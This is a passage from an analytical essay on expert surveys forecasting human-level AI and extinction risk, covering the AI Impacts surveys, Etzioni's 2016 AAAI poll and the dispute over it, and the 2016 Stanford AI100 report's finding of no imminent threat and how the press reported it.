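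Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most such traits had no statistically significant association with forecasts of HLMI. However, respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates, and because people in Asia were less likely to reply, the survey's overall forecast is probably slightly too late. A rough correction moves the year by which HLMI is given a 50% chance by less than a year.

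The shortage of industry researchers is a bigger problem. Companies build the largest models, and their staff see results months before anyone else. If the busiest people at those companies were the most likely to ignore the email, the survey missed the group with the most recent information. Comparing job titles cannot settle this, because two people with the same employer and citation count may hold opposite views about the future.

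Most public criticism has been about risk rather than dates. In each wave the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to reply. Grace responded in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She points out that people who disliked the questions could have left when they saw them, yet 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people in the sample, the median answer would still be 5%.

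That arithmetic works because the missing group is so small. It doesn't apply to the 85% who never started the survey, and for them Grace relies on other evidence. The invitation did not mention risk. In 2022 she tried different logos and affiliations, including that of an institute well known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic difference in the number of replies. Her best argument is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote a view on the subject, so this is a strong reply to the claim that activists produced the 5% figure.

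The choice to respond could still have biased the predicted dates. Enthusiasts who expect HLMI soon might answer an email about "the future of AI progress" more readily than people who find the subject silly, whether or not either group worries about extinction. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which suggests that few were committed enthusiasts, although milder enthusiasts would have picked a lower option.

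In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who refused the survey a link through which they could say why, and twelve did. Two cited consequences they feared from this sort of research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Some researchers therefore do stay away because of their opinions, but twelve people out of tens of thousands prove little else. Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests that a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra recruits answer differently.

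### Experts in AI, amateurs at forecasting

The figure of 7.6% is reassuring about who replied, but it also means that more than nine in ten of these experts did not claim to have thought a great deal about the date of HLMI before giving one. The survey took a quarter of an hour and covered many other subjects.

Some of the answers show that respondents were rushed. In 2023 about 200 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, but an event that is 60% likely by 2033 cannot be only 40% likely by 2043. Grace and colleagues discarded those sets. The aggregate forecasts are also inconsistent. They put a 50% chance on HLMI within 24 years, and a 50% chance on AI solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics within 27 years. HLMI cannot arrive first, because mathematicians sometimes solve such problems and a machine that beats human workers at every task must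 be able to do so too. Different people answered the two questions, which explains some of the mismatch, but random groups of this size should not differ by much.

Researchers may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of health care with 56 and management with 49. Respondents know much more about the difficulties of research than about those of nursing or running a company, so these other jobs may seem simpler to them than they are.

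The wisdom of crowds, which defenders of such surveys often cite, depends on people's errors being more or less independent, so that they cancel out in the average. AI researchers follow the same news and try the same new models, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. The average forecast moved thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which looks like a shared reaction of this kind. Either the 2022 respondents had badly underestimated what was coming, or the 2023 respondents were too impressed by ChatGPT. Either way, one of the two averages was much less reliable than its narrow confidence band suggested.

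Grace and colleagues also tried a method that didn't require respondents to make predictions. Each respondent estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and the researchers assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that people gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL. The agreement with the HLMI estimate is mildly encouraging, though 19 years is probably too long, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the opposite. But human-level performance in a single area, such as speech recognition, is far short of a machine that can do everything.

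Grace and colleagues, who run the surveys, write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that governments have to guess about AI whenever they decide whether to regulate it, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a sensible reason to run the surveys, but it does not justify planning around 2047 in particular.

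Another complaint is that few people answered each question. This was a fair criticism in 2016, when the FAOL result rested on 97 sets of answers. AI Impacts points out that the small number does not bias the result, because the software chose those people at random. It does make the result noisy, however. The forecast date for FAOL seemed to move 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, but that change deserves little weight because it rests on only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The 2023 survey had 1,714 answers on HLMI, so sampling noise matters less there than the survey's other problems.

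### Since October 2023

The 2023 survey predates most of what AI can now do. Respondents knew GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2, chatbots that replied at once and could do little on their own. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents that carry out long pieces of work unaided came after that. Published researchers gave the 2047 estimate in a single month of 2023, and their views had shifted a lot in the previous fourteen months, so it is not a reliable guide to their opinion today.

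AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". In May 2026 that post was still the latest on the AI Impacts blog. When the results appear, they too will reflect opinions from before the models of 2025 and 2026.

A team at University College London has since carried out an even larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. It asked about attitudes, including the question "What worries you most about AI?", and does not help predict when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the answers matter for what they reveal about perceptions of risk, not for "their predictive power". Grace, whose own survey is the obvious rival, notes that only 4% of the people invited responded and that the team apparently excluded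 a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

The London team's result conflicts less with the AI Impacts surveys than the headline suggests, though the team presents it as a correction to the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else, and Grace's respondents did much the same in 2023. 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of eleven possible dangers.

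## How the wording of a question moves the answer

In its surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different versions of what was meant to be much the same question. If two large groups then give very different answers, the difference must come from the question itself. In 2023 some people answered about all tasks (HLMI) and others about all occupations (FAOL). Within each group, half gave years and half gave probabilities. The raw answers published by Adamczewski show each of the four groups' median estimate of the chance that machines would reach the stated milestone within twenty years.

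| | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 50% | 30% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | Under 10% | 2% |

All four figures come from the same profession in the same month.

### Tasks and occupations

Katja Grace meant the word "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation, seen as one complicated task, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee. On that reading HLMI can't come before FAOL, because machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet respondents put HLMI first in all three surveys, and in 2023 the 50% years were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Respondents in 2016 put HLMI before the automation of even a single job, AI research. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a median wait of 40 years for an even chance of HLMI and 50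 years for an even chance that machines could replace AI researchers.

The 69-year gap in 2023 is partly due to how it was calculated. People who gave probabilities for FAOL answered only for dates up to 2073, and their median for 2073 was 10%. Fitted curves supplied the probabilities for later dates, and curves of that type always rise to 100% eventually, even if a respondent thought FAOL impossible. Answers given in years needed no such extension. Their median waits for a 50% chance were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, still a 50-year difference between two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

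Several explanations are available, and the data count against some of them. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so perhaps the FAOL group was allowing for wars or bans. A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have had to expect. Let d be the chance of getting through the next twenty years without any. If HLMI and FAOL were the same event, the chance of FAOL in that time would be at least d × 30%. The median answer was 2%, so

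d ≤ 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 7%.

For this explanation to hold, the typical respondent would have had to be about 93% sure of a major disruption by 2043. In 2016 the two medians were 10% and 0.01%, so the typical respondent would have had to be nearly certain. Medians from separate groups can't be combined this exactly, but the gaps are far too large for expected disruption to explain.

Alternatively, the FAOL group may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues thought this misreading possible after testing the questions on people beforehand. It would mean that respondents expected firms to go on hiring humans for half a century or more after machines could do any job more cheaply. It also fits badly with the group's answers a few lines earlier. In 2016 their median estimate for an even chance of automation was 10 years for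 truck drivers and 13.5 for shop assistants. Those would be very bold forecasts of adoption, so respondents would have to have misread only the last question.

Some respondents probably also imagined robots when they thought about occupations and only software when they thought about tasks. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between their answers, because the 2016 respondents expected machines to take longer to master AI research, which is mostly desk work, than to master "every task".

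The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is that the word "task" is the cause. It can suggest something short and well specified, like transcribing a recording, whereas a job includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. This would explain the odd result for AI researchers.

The earlier questions probably affected the answers too. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In 2016 the median time to a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for that last occupation and 90 years for FAOL. FAOL cannot come before the last job is automated, so some of these answers were careless. But the two medians are so close that many respondents may have reused their date for the hardest job they could think of. The HLMI group had instead looked at a few tasks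 drawn at random from a list, most of which respondents expected within about ten years.

The surveys can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the list of jobs, because the two always appeared together. Asking about all occupations without the list would separate them, and asking the same people both questions might too. The former employee also suggests a test that needs no new survey. Tasks were assigned at random, so anyone with the data could check whether people who got hard tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

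A commenter on the post suggests that some respondents gave distant dates for FAOL because it would mean machines running companies and governments, which they preferred not to think about. But HLMI would mean the same, and nobody seems to have tested the idea.

Cues this small could not move a settled forecast by decades, and other answers also suggest that many people don't have one. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. The median was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10%, although the second outcome is one case of the first and so can't be more likely. They also cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by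 a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

Some changes of wording have little or no effect. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about funding and attention for AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on bias, and this made no detectable difference to the answers. Respondents may already have had an opinion on the subject.

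It is also doubtful that researchers as a group expect FAOL around 2116. When Adamczewski looked at individual FAOL curves for the years 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI curves did not split like this. The FAOL group may really be divided, or half of them may have understood the question differently from the other half. The former employee is willing to round 2116 to "maybe never", and says his main uncertainty about the surveys is whether the median researcher thinks AGI is achievable in the foreseeable future, which readers can't see if they are given 2047 without 2116.

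### Asking for a year or for a probability

Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would answer from the same curve whether the question gave probabilities and asked for years or did the reverse.

In practice, fixed-years questions produce later forecasts than fixed-probabilities questions. An error in the 2016 questionnaire shows this clearly. The last date in the fixed-years question about HLMI was 40 years away instead of the intended 50, which was used for other milestones. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years. The median respondent to the fixed-years version, asked directly about 40 years, gave it a 30% chance.

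Fitting and averaging the 2023 curves separately for each version of the question gave an even chance of HLMI by 2040 (17 years) for the fixed-probabilities group and by 2057 (34 years) for the fixed-years group. Both groups read the same description of the machine, so disagreement about the meaning of "task" cannot explain the gap.

The same thing happens when the question is about a familiar job. The median fixed-years respondent in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043. Only about 15% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% chance in 2043 or later. AI Impacts had already seen the effect when it tried most of the questions on people recruited through an online marketplace for odd jobs, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

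Nobody has established why this happens, and the two explanations given here are guesses. A form with boxes for 10%, 50% and 90% may imply that the event will become 90% likely at some point. A doubter has to take the extra step of writing "never" on that form, but can just enter 0% on the fixed-years form. The dates printed on the form may also affect answers, since a person who sees "10 years" first may feel that a low probability is the cautious answer for so near a date.

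Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally. This is reasonable when there is no evidence either way. Averaging the curves from both groups gives 2047, but using only one type of question would have given a headline date of 2040 or 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the well-known 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The difference in wording doesn't explain the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because both mixed the two versions of the question in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057, comes before the combined 2022 forecast of 2060.

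### The 2016 dispute over superintelligence

The answers a survey offers can matter as much as its question. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press was exaggerating the dangers described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He also objected to Bostrom's reliance on opinion surveys for the date of human-level AI, so he ran his own poll. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for a long record of significant work in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it.

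Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose "in the next 10 years", six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him combine the last two groups and put 92.5% of the fellows in that category. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

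Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried about superintelligence. He replied in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the 2016 AI Impacts survey. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts only about a date and had inferred their views on the threat from their answers. It added that most experts might also put the worst effects of climate change more than 25 years away, and that nobody takes that as a reason to ignore them.

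Consider a fellow who thought in 2016 that superintelligence was as likely as not by 2045. That was 29 years off, so the right box to tick was "more than 25 years". Suppose the fellow's probability rose evenly from zero in 2016 to 50% in 2045. By 2041, when Etzioni's 25 years ran out, it would have reached

50% × 25/29 ≈ 43%.

Suppose the fellow also gave superintelligence a one-in-five chance of turning out badly for humanity, which is about what the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave for HLMI. The chance of superintelligence arriving within 25 years and turning out badly would be 0.43 × 0.2, or nearly 9%. Most people would find that alarming. Yet Etzioni would count this fellow as unconcerned, along with the 20 who thought superintelligence would never happen. A colleague who gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 would have ticked a different box, though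 the two hardly disagree.

Dafoe and Russell also argued, correctly, that the poll agreed with the survey it was supposed to refute. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer among the most cited authors gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence only a 50% chance of following within thirty years. Most people with those opinions would have chosen "more than 25 years" too. Bostrom himself thought the survey medians put too little weight on late dates.

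Some of their other points were weaker. They wrote that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked "people who should really know" about the danger, and that more than half of the most cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors had replied. They also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That reads too much into the poll in the other direction, because a fellow who gave superintelligence a 60% chance of ever arriving would probably have picked a period rather than "never".

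Etzioni's poll was decent evidence for the narrower claim that a newspaper calling superintelligence imminent was not reporting the fellows' view, since very few of those who replied expected it before 2041. But Bostrom had not called it imminent either, and had written that his argument didn't depend on an approaching breakthrough.

In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that both sides agreed on the need for data and that "time will tell" on their remaining differences, but he did not defend the 25-year cutoff.

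### Which differences are differences of opinion

Two groups disagree only if they have answered the same question. By that test, opinion really did change between 2022 and 2023, and researchers educated in Asia and in North America really did disagree in 2016. People who answer the same version of a question also disagree a great deal. Among fixed-probabilities respondents in 2023, the 15th-percentile respondent put an even chance of HLMI 7 years away, and the 85th-percentile respondent put it 50 years away.

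Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 doesn't show that one set of researchers is more sceptical than another. The same applies to differences between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups. Etzioni and Bostrom's defenders did disagree, but about risk, and the polls on each side gave similar dates.

Most comparisons between surveys mix several effects. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 as their 50% year for HLMI, while the 2016 aggregate forecast was 2061, 21 years later. Müller and Bostrom asked only fixed-probabilities questions. The median answer to that version in 2016 was 2057, according to AI Impacts, so the type of question and the method of averaging account for about four of the 21 years. The other 17 could reflect differences between the respondents, or the stricter definition of HLMI, which Grace and her colleagues adopted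 partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly weak machine. The published answers aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

Wording also matters when comparing researchers' forecasts with those of company heads and authors. Someone who announces "AGI by 2030" is giving a date, as fixed-probabilities respondents do, so the fairer comparison from the 2023 survey is 2040 rather than 2047, provided the person means an even chance of a machine like HLMI. Some questions don't produce a date at all. For a 2025 report, AAAI asked researchers whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI. A person could answer "no" and still expect AGI within ten years by some other method.

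## The 2016 Stanford One Hundred Year Study report

A panel's findings depend on its terms of reference, much as a survey's results depend on its questions. For *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), seventeen experts were asked to describe how AI might change daily life in a North American city over the next fifteen years. They were not asked when machines would match human intelligence, and they mentioned only in passing that they found no cause for concern about an imminent threat to humankind.

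### A committee to ask and a panel to answer

AI100 was the idea of Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory and had organised a smaller study of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009. According to GeekWire, he and his wife, Mary, created the endowment. He approached Stanford in early 2014, and the university agreed in June. Horvitz wrote in a set of slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the money is meant to last "for as long as Stanford exists".

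The programme's standing committee picks a theme and recruits a new study panel about every five years, and the panel writes the report. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, chaired the first committee, and Horvitz was one of its seven members.

Horvitz had already listed eighteen possible topics in his founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014). Most were practical, such as privacy, law, warfare and the slow arrival of useful AI in hospitals. Under one topic, the loss of control of AI systems, he asked whether a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion was possible, how it might come about, and what people could do beforehand to make it less likely. He doubted that this was the main problem, and wrote elsewhere in the memo that delays in putting valuable AI to use would probably continue to outweigh the concerns people had raised. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford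 to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015), which covered the launch, his example question was when the law would require a telephone helpline to tell callers that they were talking to a machine.

The committee had expected several years to plan, but had less time because AI was entering daily life and attracting intense public interest. *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a 2015 article that Horvitz co-wrote, mentions "several luminaries" who had spoken about a threat to humanity's future. In the summer of 2015 the committee drew up a charge on a shortened schedule and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the panel.

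According to Grosz and Stone's summary in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), the panel was asked to identify likely advances over fifteen years and their effects on city life, say what technical and legal work those advances would need, and discuss the ethical problems. The summary does not cover human-level AI or loss of control, so Horvitz's question about superintelligence was not put to the first panel.

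The panel started work in the autumn of 2015. Its members held brainstorming sessions online, drafted several sections in a single day at a conference in February 2016, revised them, and met again in July to agree on the main messages. The report came out on 1 September and was about 28,000 words long.

Fourteen of the seventeen authors worked in the United States. Most were AI researchers from universities and companies such as Microsoft, and the others included a law professor and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of a well-known book on automation and jobs. At least two had argued in public against fears of runaway AI. One was Oren Etzioni, whose poll of AAAI fellows appeared later that month. Another was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* called it a mistake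 to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years.

The panel had no equally prominent member from the other side, such as Stuart Russell, and nobody from DeepMind, which was openly trying to build general intelligence. But its members' views on timing were probably close to mainstream opinion. None of the eighty fellows who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years.

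### What the framing brought in and left out

The committee chose 2030 as the horizon, and for each subject the panel looked back fifteen years and forward fifteen. This range suited technologies already on their way to market. For example, the panel could explain that AI in radiology was held up because hospitals had only recently digitised their archives and privacy rules kept them from pooling images. It predicted that by 2030 software would help sort scans but not replace radiologists.

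A fixed horizon works less well for an event that could come at almost any time. The most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Linear interpolation gives about 19% by 2030. Someone with those views would think HLMI most likely to arrive after the period the report covered, if at all, but would still see about a one-in-five chance of it arriving sooner. A report on the most likely course of events has no obvious place to discuss that chance.

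The committee also chose the typical North American city as the report's setting, which kept the forecasts concrete. The panel wrote about parking, commuting, police cameras and help for old people at home, and about which American agencies regulate what. The committee acknowledged in the preface that this choice put military uses of AI outside the report's scope. Grosz and Stone add that there was too little time to study cities elsewhere. A less obvious drawback is that studying a city mainly means studying how people use AI. The report has no chapter on the companies and governments competing to build more capable systems, though the speed of that competition affects when human-level AI might arrive.

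Within the city, the panel itself chose eight areas: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment, and entertainment. Looking at them separately showed that better AI does not automatically lead to better products. The first Roomba, in 2002, ran on 512 bytes of memory. By 2016 there were sixteen million Roombas, and the technology existed for such robots to build a three-dimensional map of the house. But home robots still did little except clean floors, because steps obstructed them, reliable machinery was expensive, and there were few other jobs that people would pay for a robot to do.

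The eight areas do not include scientific research or AI research. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI systems taking over the work of improving AI, so the report's discussion of cars, schools and hospitals does not help a reader judge whether that argument is sound.

The panel also described AI in terms of specialized applications rather than general intelligence. It called AI a science and a set of technologies, and said each application "typically requires years of specialized research". That was a fair account of the field in 2016, when a program that played Go could not also drive a car, and it helped readers see why success in one area was little evidence of success in another. General intelligence is not among the eleven active research areas the report lists, which range from deep learning to crowdsourcing.

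But the panel's more philosophical definition, a few pages later, is hard to reconcile with the idea that general intelligence is out of reach. It places calculators, animal brains and human brains on one spectrum. The difference between a calculator and a brain, the panel wrote, is "not one of kind, but of scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". If that is right, engineers are already making progress toward human-level AI. Reaching it may take a very long time, but the definition gives no reason to think that progress will stop before then.

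Finally, the panel set out to correct popular misconceptions by giving the public an accurate picture of AI, which it contrasted with the "frightening, futurist portrayals" in films and novels. This let it move readers' attention from robot uprisings to problems they were likely to meet, such as biased police software and the loss of driving jobs. It also meant that the panel argued against Hollywood and the popular press, whose portrayals were easier to rebut than the arguments of Bostrom or Russell. The report doesn't use the words "singularity" or "superintelligence", and it doesn't include Good's 1965 argument or any survey of when researchers expected human-level AI.

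The panel also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow AI development or drive it underground, and hold back work on safety. This concern is reasonable, but it gave the panel a motive to reassure people as well as inform them.

### The finding on threats to humankind

The panel stated this finding in two sentences of the executive summary. It "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and it wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so "in the near future".

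Together the two sentences suggest that AI is not an imminent threat to humankind because it could become one only if machines had lasting goals of their own, and no such machines exist or are likely soon. The weakest step is the assumption that a threat requires such goals, which the panel never states. People could do enormous harm with AI weapons that have no goals of their own, but the report did not cover military uses. A system could also do damage without intending anything, by carrying out a badly specified instruction too well. In its chapter on law, the panel discusses AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect.

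The second sentence is also vague. A chess program has a goal until the game ends, and a delivery robot has one until it hands over the parcel. The panel doesn't explain how much longer a goal would have to last to count as long-term, or how anyone would recognise intent in a machine. "Near future" presumably means before 2030, since the next sentence describes what was likely to emerge by then instead. The panel gives no probability for "likely", but in ordinary English an event with a 19% chance is not likely. One of Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors could therefore have accepted the sentence, at least if machines with lasting goals were to arrive at about the same time as HLMI.

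### Nothing now, nothing soon, nothing to study

People who cite the report as reassurance may mean that no existing machine threatens humankind, that no machine will for some time, or that the subject is not worth studying.

The panel claimed that AI did not threaten humankind in 2016, and it had good evidence. It found only specialised systems in its review of the field, and its critics agreed on this point.

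It also claimed that nothing would do so soon, but its support for this is indirect. The panel pointed out that AI techniques tend to improve in small steps, and the slow progress of home robots fits that pattern. But the report also contains evidence against the claim. In 2004, no team finished an American government race for driverless vehicles on a limited desert course. Eight years later, after what the panel called "speedy and surprising progress", such cars had become a serious commercial project, and in 2016 Google was testing them on city streets. The panel described AI's overall rate of progress as "patchy and unpredictable". If progress is unpredictable, the fact that something has not happened yet is not enough to support a forecast that it will not happen within fifteen years.

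The finding that nothing would happen soon appears only in the executive summary. No later chapter argues for it, and none of the report's 161 footnotes supports it. At least one panel member had relevant data, because AAAI had sent out Etzioni's question in March 2016, four months before the panel's last meeting. So the finding deserves some weight as the judgement of well-informed people, but it is not the result of an investigation.

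The panel came nearest to a forecast about human-level machines in its chapter on employment, where it called it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation. It gave no probability there either. Judging by their answers about occupations, the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed that year would have broadly agreed, since their aggregate forecast gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2036. But their answers about tasks, which gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, would have made "highly unlikely" harder to defend.

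The panel called for more public and private funding for research on AI's effects on society, including its safety. AI100 exists because its founder thought that the answers to questions about these effects would change and that someone should keep checking them. Still, the panel's research recommendations concentrate on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and do not mention the control of very capable systems.

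The panel went further in the overview than in its official finding. It contrasted real AI with films and wrote that a "race of superhuman robots" was not in sight and was probably not even possible. If superhuman machines are impossible, there is nothing to study. The panel offered no argument for this claim, which attracted more criticism than the finding did.

### How "imminent" got lost

Stanford News' announcement, *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, opened with the question of how to share the wealth that AI would create. It gave little reason for headlines about killer robots, but other outlets ran them.

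GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares, "at least for the next 15 years", which is close to what the panel meant. Cosmic Log's *Study* (2016), a copy of the same story, leaves the time limit out of its headline, which says that AI "will change our lives but won't kill us". Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* hints at a limit with the words "next generation". Jobs & Hire's *AI Robot Isn't Dangerous To Humankind, Stanford Study Confirms* (2016) includes no time limit.

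All of these articles, even the weakest, kept a time limit in the text, but their headlines dropped it, and many people read only the headlines. Removing the word "imminent" was enough to turn a statement about the next fifteen years into one about AI in general. These few examples can't show how common such headlines were across the coverage, which included the *New York Times* and the BBC.

Headlines that said "Study confirms" also changed the kind of claim, because they suggested that researchers had tested whether AI was dangerous and found that it was not. The panel had found no cause for concern, which could be true even if it had not investigated the question thoroughly.

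People involved with the report shared the responsibility with journalists. The overview's remark about superhuman robots could support a headline without a time limit. In his slides that December, Horvitz kept the word "imminent" when he quoted the finding, but he put it under the title "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", which again presented it as an answer to science fiction. Digital Trends quotes Stone as telling an interviewer that some people feared robots would suddenly and spontaneously start doing things nobody wanted. He was "highly optimistic" that AI would improve the world.

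### Objections from Russell and Tegmark

The best-known critics accepted the finding. Russell told a reporter by email, in an article reposted by gotcha!, that he agreed there was no cause for concern about an imminent threat, but he questioned whether the overall outlook was too rosy. In the same article Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with technological threats to human survival, agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities. But he thought it might have been too hasty in dismissing the risk from unforeseen technological shifts. He called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial" and said some AI researchers found it too pessimistic.

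The sentence is reassuring but also pessimistic, because the panel was calming people about AI's dangers by doubting that AI researchers could ever fully succeed.

Russell later returned to that sentence in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that people had often dismissed the risks of superintelligence by arguing that it could never exist, but that it was surprising to hear this from AI researchers. As far as he knew, it was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible.

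He overstated his case a little. The panel wrote "probably", and "a race of superhuman robots" can mean the robot armies in films rather than any machine that outperforms people. Researchers had also expressed similar doubts before. At AI@50 in 2006, many voters said that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence, though this was a vote at a conference rather than a published statement. In Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015), Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said that there would be no intelligence explosion and no existential threat. He was ruling out a runaway process, which is a narrower claim than ruling out superhuman machines.

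The main objection still holds after these corrections. A panel that speaks for a field should not tell the public that something is probably impossible without giving a reason, especially when its own definition of intelligence suggests the opposite. The first panel offered reassurance without doing the kind of study Horvitz had described in his memo. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he thought that studies might do this by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible.

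### Grosz and Stone's defence

Grosz and Stone published their account of the report in 2018. They defended its scope mainly by explaining how little time there had been. The committee had chosen cities as a theme because they bring many technologies together in one setting, and it expected later panels to cover military uses and the rest of the world. Grosz and Stone conceded that, as several readers had said, the panel should have been more diverse in geography and field. They reported that the committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing a more inclusive process.

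This is a good defence of what the report covers. No single panel could have dealt with all eighteen of Horvitz's topics in under a year, and a series meant to run for a century can take them in turn. The detailed chapters were also useful to decision-makers. According to Grosz and Stone, the report helped shape a series of White House workshops, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the 2017 announcement of a national AI strategy.

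They also defended the decision to concentrate on specialised AI, writing that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". The AI of the time needed different methods for driving a car and folding laundry, so people were wrong to assume that a machine able to do one should be able to do the other, as a person usually can. This is the best argument anyone connected with the report gave for expecting nothing dramatic soon. But it depends on AI continuing to need a separate method for each job. It gives no reason to think that researchers would never find a more general method, or that finding one would take more than fifteen years.

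Their defence of the report's tone is less convincing. They explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment by people central to the field. But the critics were disputing whether fears about superintelligence are excessive. A panel that leaves out a position because it seems extreme can't use its own report as evidence that the position is wrong.

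Grosz and Stone, the chairs of the committee and the panel, did not defend the remark about superhuman robots. They listed the report's most important messages, on jobs, bias, health, education, regulation and research funding, but left out the finding about an imminent threat, which had produced many of the headlines.

Stone and Horvitz later wrote about AI's long-term importance in much stronger terms. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that Stone co-wrote, warned of "significant risks and challenges" and suggested that the next several decades "may well be a turning point for humanity". That doesn't contradict a finding limited to the years before 2030, but it is very different from telling readers that superhuman machines are probably impossible.

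## Other expert panels, from 2009 to 2026

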